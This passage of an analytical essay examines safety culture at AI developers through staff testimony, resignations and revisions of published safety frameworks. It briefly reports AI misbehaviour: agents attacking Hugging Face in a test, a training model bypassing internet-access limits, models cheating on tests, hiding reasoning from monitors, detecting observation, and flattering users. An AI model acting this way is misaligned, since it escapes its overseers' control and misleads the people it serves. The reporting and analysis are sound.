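- Companies organised their work around product launches, so a concern that might delay one was likely to go unaddressed. OpenAI's safety staff have a formal place in release decisions that most ethics staff lacked, but they still cannot block a launch. When Rakova and colleagues held a workshop on their early findings, one of the recommendations that emerged was to give people at several levels a veto.
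- Managers rewarded what they could measure, and the benefits of ethics work were difficult to quantify. Safety teams have more numbers to offer, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees would add a warning, because some of them considered a misleading measure worse than none.
- Frequent reorganisations cut ethics staff off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. OpenAI has rearranged its safety teams repeatedly since 2023, so this obstacle may have changed least.

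Staff who lacked authority had to rely on persuasion, which depended on their personal standing. Ali and colleagues conclude that individuals, especially those from marginalised backgrounds, took considerable risks when they raised concerns. Some of the volunteers in the earlier interviews had also risked their own promotion, and several people had left their organisations within a year or so of speaking to the researchers.

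A small change in this personal risk can have a large effect on what executives hear. Suppose six employees notice the same fault, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If fear of the consequences cuts each person's chance to 10%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to 0.9⁶, or about 53%. In practice, people watch one another before they speak, so one person's silence may encourage others to stay silent too.

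### What secrecy does to the evidence

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because their company's lawyers had advised them about intellectual property. At most one person in six took part, so the views of most of those contacted are unknown.

Suppose 20 of 25 interviewees say their company ignored a serious concern, and 125 other people refused to talk. The true share among all 150 could be anywhere from 13%, if none of those who refused had the same experience, to 97%, if all of them did. The interviews can't narrow this range. People with grievances may be more willing to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are, but those with the most serious grievances may also have the most to fear from legal action.

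The way researchers recruit and question people can also bias their findings. Both Ali's and Rakova's teams relied partly on interviewees to recommend others, who are likely to share their views. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, which probably encouraged people to describe them. Only four of their 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, so the product managers who supposedly put launches first had little chance to give their side. They might have said that some ethics reviews were slow or vague, or that staff raised more concerns than any team could address.

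Confidentiality also limits what researchers can record and publish. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews and relied on notes for the others. Some participants asked to check these notes for identifying details. Ali and colleagues changed the names of people and companies. These precautions protect staff, but they prevent readers from comparing named companies, and without that comparison readers cannot separate the effect of culture from that of competition.

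Some of the researchers worked in the industry they were studying. Rakova's co-authors included employees of Accenture and Spotify, and one of Ali's worked at Google. Insiders can win the trust of people who would not answer a stranger's email, but they may also be slower to question assumptions they share with those people.

The Stanford researchers could compare firms statistically because chief executives gave them access, but they learned about each firm's culture from its leaders. An executive who believes that colleagues keep one another in check may not know that junior staff are afraid to speak. The ethics researchers heard from staff further down, but could not count how common these experiences were or link them to what each company later did.

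Researchers could overcome much of this by asking safety staff, product staff and executives at several AI developers the same questions. They could ask each person how many concerns they had noticed in the past year, how many they had reported and what happened next. For the survey to be informative, they would have to publish results and response rates separately for each company and team. If 90% of executives responded but only 20% of safety staff did, the combined average would be misleadingly reassuring. Developers would also have to release staff in writing from any confidentiality agreement that covered their answers, and let someone outside the company hold the data.

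## Testimony of current and former staff

Without a survey of staff, outsiders depend on those who choose to speak. Staff can describe what published policies leave out, such as how rushed a launch was or what happened to a colleague who objected. Readers can judge these accounts more easily if they separate what the staff saw from what the staff concluded. An employee who writes that her team never received the computing power executives had promised is reporting an event that others can confirm or deny. If she adds that the executives care more about products than safety, she is inferring a motive, and a colleague who saw the same event may infer a different motive.

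### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI then dissolved the team.

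Leike was well placed to know what his team received. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had pledged the team 20% of its computing power, but Fortune later reported that the team never got it. If so, the pledge fits a pattern Cyert and March described, in which a company secures a group's cooperation with a promise about policy and later neglects that promise. Leike's co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, who had announced his departure days earlier, gave the public the opposite impression of the company. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most tasks.

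OpenAI long asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and shared the details with the news site Vox. After Vox exposed the practice, OpenAI dropped it and released most former staff from their agreements. This makes it hard to compare testimony from before and after the change. People who left before May 2024 may have stayed silent only because they had signed, and some of the later growth in criticism may reflect new freedom to speak rather than worse conduct.

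In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that they expected repercussions but does not show that they would have faced any. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name and said he had nothing to warn about at the company.

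Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left by August. This was one former employee's estimate, but Fortune also named eight people who had left since Leike and Sutskever did. Schneider's theory predicts departures like these when cautious staff no longer fit in. People also leave a dissolved team simply because the jobs they came to do no longer exist.

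Some of the later leavers put more weight on competition. Steven Adler, a safety researcher whose departure Fortune (2025) covered, argued that even a developer that wanted to be careful would feel pressed to speed up because its rivals could cut corners. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert, and fresh claims* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage had led a team that thought about how OpenAI and society could prepare for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

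### David Robinson's case against trial and error

In *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* (The Atlantic, 3 October 2026), David Robinson agreed with others who had left that AI companies were not careful enough, but argued that the problem went deeper than particular rules or laws.

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura de la empresa* (2026) reported that, according to his LinkedIn profile, he was in the Safety Systems team for the last two of those years. His role let him see what evidence the company had before each launch and how it chose to present it. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) considered his reliability and noted that he was not a programmer and came from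 outside the Silicon Valley world. He is therefore a weaker witness on whether a technical safeguard would work, but not on how staff prepared for a launch.

Robinson argues that the people who succeeded at OpenAI bet early that larger models would be more capable, and that being right rewarded their extreme confidence. He says this confidence led to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. In his view, iterative deployment puts that optimism into practice. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*, and that the failures grow as models become more capable.

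According to the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026), Robinson quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, as seeing a real risk of an irreversible loss of control in the near future. If Christiano is right, a company may not get a second attempt. Robinson concluded that the time for trial and error was over.

Much of his account is interpretation, but his observation about his colleagues' experience is easy to check. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft safe, preventing nuclear meltdowns or protecting the financial system from collapse. He wanted developers to hire such people and to run their operations more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

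In The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, the engineer blamed recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". Speed matters because extra layers of safety help much less when one mistake can disable them all. Suppose a company has three safeguards that each fail one time in 20. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 8,000 times. But if the same hurried team sets up all three, and once in 500 times makes an error that switches them all off, the company is at least 16 times as likely to have no protection. Anthropic has admitted that a configuration error turned off some of its safeguards.

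Experience from other industries would not be enough on its own. Boeing employed many aviation safety experts and still put the 737 MAX into service. Engineers also understand reactor failures far better than anyone understands what determines an advanced model's actions. Robinson accepted the second point. He called for new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and wanted this done before companies build much more capable ones.

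OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The pauses are evidence against the view that the company never slows down, but the main ones followed failures, which fits Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems as they arise. OpenAI's reply did not address his point about the missing expertise.

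Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this almost impossible because the company moved so fast. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he also doubted companies would reform themselves, and thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside. His view gives considerable support to those who blame competition, because if only outside pressure can change a company's habits, its market has at least helped to keep them in place.

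### What iterative deployment is supposed to teach

The essay started an argument among people who had helped make iterative deployment normal. AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces much of it. Brundage said he regretted helping to spread the idea, though it may have made sense at the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" disagreed, calling the practice a massive success. He argued that if models had now become too dangerous to scale much further, developers would have learned this through iterative deployment.

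Whether Roon or Robinson is right depends partly on whether failures become rarer faster than they become more harmful. Suppose a company learns enough from each release to cut the chance of a serious failure by 20%, while greater capability makes a failure 20% more harmful. Expected harm then falls by 4% per release (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96), which fits Roon's confidence. If failures instead become 50% more harmful each time, expected harm rises by 20% per release (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), or about sixfold over ten releases, even though failures become much rarer. That would fit Robinson's alarm. Nobody has measured either rate, and the calculation does not apply to a failure so bad that there is no next release.

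Brundage then limited his objection to products shipped with flaws that staff already knew about, since this speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. He accepted learning from experience what a company could learn in no other way. This narrower objection is much easier to test, because investigators can check whether anyone had recorded a flaw before the release that exposed it.

OpenAI has admitted to one such case. In April 2025 it released an update to a ChatGPT model although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "off", and the model turned out to flatter users excessively. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call", as NBC Los Angeles reports in *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*. This admission is better evidence than a critic's recollection because a company has little reason to invent it. Roon could still argue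 that the case supports his side, since OpenAI learned from users' complaints how serious the testers' vague concerns had been.

Robinson's main examples fit his criticism less well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and in the later incident he cited, a model in training bypassed limits on its internet access. Neither model was on sale, so a stricter rule about public release would not have prevented either event. His criticism is stronger if it covers the practice of trying things and fixing problems afterwards, both internally and in public releases.

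Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team and left the company in July 2026, called the core of Robinson's critique substantial and correct. He thought practices that had worked for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Robinson likewise described the need for outside expertise as new. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI should have hired these experts much earlier, because a developer should prepare for the models it expects to build. Achiam's view implies that OpenAI's safety culture was adequate and then fell behind, whereas Mowshowitz thinks it was inadequate all along.

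### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. The company first said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni was working to preserve the company's ability to monitor how its models reason.

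The three researchers published a letter to board members and several of OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October, and each posted an account online. The table is based on reports by The Indian Express (2026), Financial Express and the Associated Press (2026).

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
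| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He leaked nothing, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email inbox | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |

The researchers also denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about model designs that would make reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak had been warning for months about the loss of monitoring and believed that OpenAI fired him for doing so. Balesni believed that the company had put its near-term interests ahead of safety.

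OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them, and that it was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

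Neither side has proved its case in public. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was or which policy each person broke. The researchers know what managers told them but can only infer why the managers acted. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may break a rule while raising a legitimate concern, and a manager may enforce that rule more strictly against someone who has been a nuisance. An independent reviewer could check for such uneven enforcement by comparing the three cases with OpenAI's treatment of other staff who had mishandled similar information. Achiam accepted that safety researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets, but said that the type of information mattered greatly and that OpenAI had disclosed too little about it.

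Tech Brew's *One exit after another* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 over alleged sexual discrimination. She denied the allegation. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT before she was fired, but this does not establish that her opposition led to the firing.

The dismissals could make staff more cautious about speaking even if OpenAI was entirely justified. In their letter, the researchers described former colleagues who no longer knew which contacts with outside experts the company allowed. They also said that OpenAI had been developing its internal policies during the METR investigation. People who are unsure what is forbidden tend to avoid permitted conduct too. OpenAI could show the remaining staff what they were still free to do by publishing an anonymised description of the conduct it had punished.

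### Accounts from other developers

If OpenAI's culture were the main cause of its problems, staff at other developers should describe something different. Anthropic is the obvious comparison, because its founders left OpenAI over concerns about OpenAI's priorities.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. In his resignation letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people at Anthropic to let their values govern their actions, but he gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The letter is weak evidence about risk tolerance because readers cannot tell which decisions he had in mind or whether they concerned dangerous models.

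Jacob Coxon had worked at both companies before he resigned from Anthropic in September. He accused both of acting irresponsibly and of racing towards an AI that could improve itself. His experience of both makes the comparison valuable, and the fact that he found so little difference between them supports competition as the explanation. However, his best-known claim, that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, is a forecast, so outsiders cannot learn from it how either company weighed a particular risk.

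Parekh (2026) lists Coxon among more than a thousand researchers who apparently signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Parekh also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. When senior executives sign beside their staff, a letter shows shared worry about the industry rather than a revolt against management. This too fits the competition explanation, in which many people would prefer to slow down but nobody wants to do it alone.

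Mowshowitz, who talks to staff at several developers, found a much greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than elsewhere. But he also met people there who expected to muddle through because they thought they ran their operations better than their rivals did. His impressions are second-hand, and he chose whom to talk to, but few other direct comparisons are available.

Evidence about Google and Meta comes mostly from one investigation. In May 2025, the broadcaster CNBC spoke to more than a dozen AI professionals, some of them former employees of the companies they described and some unnamed. They reported tighter development schedules and a shift from research to products. Former Meta employees said the company had pushed aside its long-standing research unit in favour of the group that built AI products. The unit did general research, so its decline is only indirect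 evidence about safety. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged AI staff in a memo to "turbocharge" their efforts and stop "building nanny products". The memo is firmer evidence than a recollection, but by "nanny products" Brin probably meant products that refuse or lecture too much, not products with protections against catastrophe.

Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left in the same week as Sharma, and half of its founders had gone by then. Their farewells sounded amicable, though Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Neither man said in his farewell how xAI handles safety. Scarce testimony from a company may mean that its staff are content, or equally that few of them are employed to notice dangers.

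### A favourable account of OpenAI

Not all former staff are critical of their employers. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, shortly after he left. He described well-meaning colleagues, a strong preference for action and little central planning. His team had built and launched Codex in seven weeks, and the company had grown from about 1,000 to over 3,000 people in a year. He wrote that more of them worked on safety than outsiders assumed, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. He thought OpenAI should publish more of this work.

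French-Owen worked on a product and saw the safety teams from some distance. He also left a year before the incidents that alarmed Robinson, so the two accounts could both be accurate for their time. Like French-Owen, Robinson wrote that his colleagues were smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, and both men described a company that moves very fast and trusts its staff to sort things out as they go. Because an admirer and a critic both describe this habit, it very probably exists. They disagree about whether it is safe, and an insider's experience does less to settle that question.

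### Unnamed staff and unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether the companies could safely release their most advanced internal models. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. These people worried that training by reward teaches models to cheat on tests, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning from human monitors. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

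Readers cannot check who the sources were, how many worked on safety or whether they had tested the models themselves. The two dozen sources are a tiny share of the two companies' thousands of employees, so the report cannot establish how common the view is. Outsiders cannot examine the unreleased models either, as Inc. Russia points out. The claim that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor has firmer support, because OpenAI's own system card had already reported it.

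Axios also described a split between researchers and executives over how fast AI should develop, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold a model back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

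Some current staff have voiced similar worries under their own names. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote in September that there was some chance AI could destroy humanity within a decade. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that models were getting better at detecting when somebody was watching them. These statements support the companies' claim that they tolerate open debate about danger in general, but they are weaker evidence of whether an employee could safely criticise a particular launch.

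### Who leaves, who stays and who profits

A large company is almost certain to have public resignations, even if its culture is careful. Suppose a careful developer has 3,000 employees, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of resigning in public protest in a given year. The chance of at least one such resignation that year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. One such resignation is therefore very weak evidence of a poor safety culture. The evidence is much stronger when several people leave independently and describe the same specific failure, especially if their jobs let them see it.

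Simple counts of departures also mix different complaints. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, and that a senior colleague, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Neither case shows that OpenAI misjudged the danger of a model.

Robinson's critics focused on money. According to ifanr, some online readers demanded that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. This would be useful to know but would not settle much. A former employee who still owns shares may lose money if the criticism lowers their value, which makes the criticism more credible. One who has sold them can afford to speak, but that has no bearing on whether the account is true. Other readers suspected that the essay was publicity for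 OpenAI's planned stock market flotation, on the theory that frightening claims make a product seem powerful. That theory fits the essay poorly, since Robinson's main charge was that the company is careless.

Current staff may have the self-serving bias that Babcock and colleagues found in their lawsuit experiment, since many of them own shares in their company. Those who stay silent may agree with the company, but they may also fear the managers they depend on or still hope to change the company from within.

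Before each release, a developer could ask its safety staff for their confidential opinions and have someone outside the company keep the answers. These records would help show whether staff who later resigned had been far more worried than their colleagues from the start, in which case their public statements would exaggerate the general mood, or whether most of those who stayed had been just as worried but could not speak publicly.

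## Published safety frameworks and how they become entrenched

Outsiders rarely learn what staff thought of a release, but they can often read the rules the company had promised to follow. METR proposed these safety frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce them, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

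When Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks in 2023, they gave up little by promising to hold back a dangerous model, because they had no such model. The promise matters more once the model exists, rivals are close and investors are waiting. Whether it lasts that long depends on entrenchment, the process by which a rule or routine becomes hard to change or abandon.

### How a rule can take root

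In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the sociologist Philip Selznick argued that organisations come to value some of their tools for their own sake. He called this institutionalisation, infusing something "with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". A safety framework would be institutionalised if staff still defended it after someone had shown them how to get the same protection with fewer resources. Institutionalisation makes both good and bad rules harder to bargain away.

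*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives three causes of isomorphism, the process by which organisations in the same field become alike. Governments and powerful partners make the same demands of everyone, organisations that are unsure what to do copy those that seem successful, and professionals take the same ideas from one employer to the next. A company that drops a rule all its rivals have will attract attention, which gives it a reason to keep the rule.

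Economists who study path dependence look at what people have already built around a choice. In Paul David's example, typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices owned QWERTY typewriters, and offices bought those typewriters because typists knew the layout. In an AI company, the equivalent would be the staff, tests and contracts that depend on a safety rule. Suppose dropping a safeguard would save $2 million a year but cost $10 million in new software and renegotiated contracts. A company would drop the safeguard only if it planned more than five years ahead.

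Law is the most direct way to entrench a safety framework, since a legislature can require a company to publish one and fine the company for breaking its own rules.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them, then shield everyday work from those structures. Ali and colleagues later found this decoupling among ethics staff. A safety framework could therefore become permanent as a document, with its own web page and responsible officer, and still have little influence on releases.

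### Anthropic's policy, clause by clause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advance faster than its safeguards.

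Anthropic revised the policy eight times in the next 34 months. The table follows six clauses through the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Clause | September 2023 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Anthropic stops if safeguards fall behind | Since February 2026, the duty to delay depends on rivals |
| Testing interval | Three months | Six months since October 2024 |
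| Safety margin | Tests must give warning with a sixfold growth in computing to spare | Informal estimates since October 2024 |
| Ability to self-replicate | Triggers stricter safeguards | Triggers further testing since October 2024 |
| Tests for the next safety level | Anthropic defines them before it needs them | Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025 |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | A named person oversees the policy | Kept, with more duties |

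The October 2024 revision followed a review of how well Anthropic had kept its own rules. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls on its page of policy updates. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed some test tasks without updating the policy, though the changes may have required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

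It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps more carefully, and to the changed tasks by clarifying the policy. In the other two cases it loosened the rule. It doubled the testing interval because the shorter one had pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones, and replaced the sixfold margin with a looser requirement because nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably.

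This resembles the falling standard in Cyert and March's formula, in which what an organisation did last time helps to set what it aims for next. An important difference from the normalisation of deviance at NASA is that Anthropic recorded the breaches as breaches and published them. A company whose framework was only for show would have little reason to report that it was three days late, but a company is also more likely to publish an internal review when the failures it found are small.

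Some revisions made the policy stricter. In 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research and began compiling formal reports on capabilities and safeguards. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### The end of the unconditional pledge

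Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise that the company would pause regardless of what rivals did. The announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives three reasons for the change.

Anthropic expected its thresholds to produce clear moments at which everyone could agree that a model was dangerous. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, and the test results were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

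Another of Anthropic's reasons was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Its last reason was that one company alone might be unable to provide some future safeguards. A report by RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

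These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do research on the best models. Suppose five developers each add an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe. Together they create a risk of about 4.9%, and if one withdraws, the risk falls only to about 3.9%. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. But if all five reason this way, none stops, even though stopping together would remove the whole risk.

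Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepted that readers could easily have taken the policy for a promise Anthropic could not withdraw.

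Critics based their case on that impression. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on. He thought this would make it harder for developers to trust one another, and for governments to trust developers, the next time they needed to agree. The loss of trust he predicted would damage the cooperation that Anthropic considers necessary.

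Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He did not say how many had the pause pledge in mind. Anyone who joined because of it has a fair complaint, even if the terms allowed the change.

Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, as Karnofsky rightly says, but Mowshowitz is also correct that using that right has a downside. The episode is also evidence against a simple version of the competition theory. Anthropic changed the rule because of what it expected competitors to do, though it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals move ahead, had not yet arisen. Metcalf and colleagues similarly found that ethics staff can be limited by what they think the market will allow before the market itself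 limits them.

### What the current policy still requires

PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had removed explicit references to pausing. The current text does require delays, but only in particular circumstances. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads the field with a "highly capable" model, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

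Neither duty applies when a careless rival is close behind, the case Anthropic thought likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic has promised instead to publish what it knows about its rivals' safeguards and how that affected its decision. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it themselves.

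Anthropic defines "highly capable" models as those that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress. By dramatic acceleration, it means doubling the rate of progress, so that one year brings what previously took two. If computing and better methods normally make AI systems nine times as powerful in a year, a doubled rate would make them 81 times as powerful (9 × 9).

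In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model meets this test only if the total rate of progress rises. Suppose progress without AI's help would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, and AI research tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9), but the model does not meet the test because the total is unchanged. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and reasons that a steady total is not evidence of it. The change received far less attention than the end of the pledge, but the definition determines when both duties to delay apply and when Anthropic must have an outsider review a heavily redacted risk report.

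In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause even when no clause requires it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models that November. A company with a weaker written duty can still pause, but outsiders have less basis for predicting when it will.

### OpenAI's framework from 2023 to 2026

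OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023. Staff rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

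The second version, in April 2025, replaced the four ratings with the High and Critical thresholds that OpenAI later applied to Astra. A dangerous model still needs safeguards before release, and an extremely dangerous one still needs them during development. But the standard for those safeguards became less definite. The beta required staff to give the model a particular rating with its safeguards in place, while the second version requires that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

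OpenAI also removed several commitments. It stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's risk areas. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, noticed that the company had also dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to do better in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Such tests estimate what a determined user could get from a model with extra training. Adler was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, but accused it of quietly reducing its commitments.

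In the beta, OpenAI had also promised a team effort to look for new categories of risk, and warned that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found no equivalent in the second version, to which OpenAI added its clause on relaxing safeguards after a rival's release.

OpenAI began another rewrite in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. Its November post on separate protections for research, internal use and external release suggests that the new version will be stricter at least about safeguards during development. The 2025 version mostly reserved these for Critical models, although it also required security controls for High ones.

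The Safety Advisory Group, the reports that staff submit to it and the chief executive's final say have lasted through years of turnover in safety staff, but that continuity may mean less than it seems to. An unnamed former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so divided between teams that "I could never really tell what we had promised". This is one person's experience, but it is what Meyer and Rowan would expect of a company whose framework had become permanent without guiding much of its work.

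### Rules that change as models reach them

Several developers changed a rule shortly before or after it would have affected one of their models. In May 2025 Anthropic first used ASL-3, its third level of safeguards. That month it also removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic said the danger at this level came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's protections, and that a few employees who might steal the model added little.

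On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later it replaced its whole safety policy. The clearest case is xAI, whose draft framework set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cybersecurity. Stelling and colleagues report that the final framework, published in August, did not contain them.

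The timing of these changes has two innocent explanations, although it looks as if the companies changed their requirements to make them easier to meet. People are most likely to find a rule's faults when they first have to apply it. Anthropic also revises its policy often enough that some revisions would have come close to an important release by chance. According to the dates in its changelog, about a third of all days between September 2023 and July 2026 fell within a month of a revision.

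A company's reasons for changing its framework are more informative than the timing of the change. Anthropic published an argument for each change, which outsiders can challenge. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable explanation from xAI or Google DeepMind. xAI's changes included replacing "would" with "may" in many statements about the company's actions. Google DeepMind's third framework replaced the named councils that had reviewed its plans with an "appropriate governance function", and no longer gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. A company can strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public text, but without an explanation, readers cannot tell whether it has.

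### What lasted and what gave way

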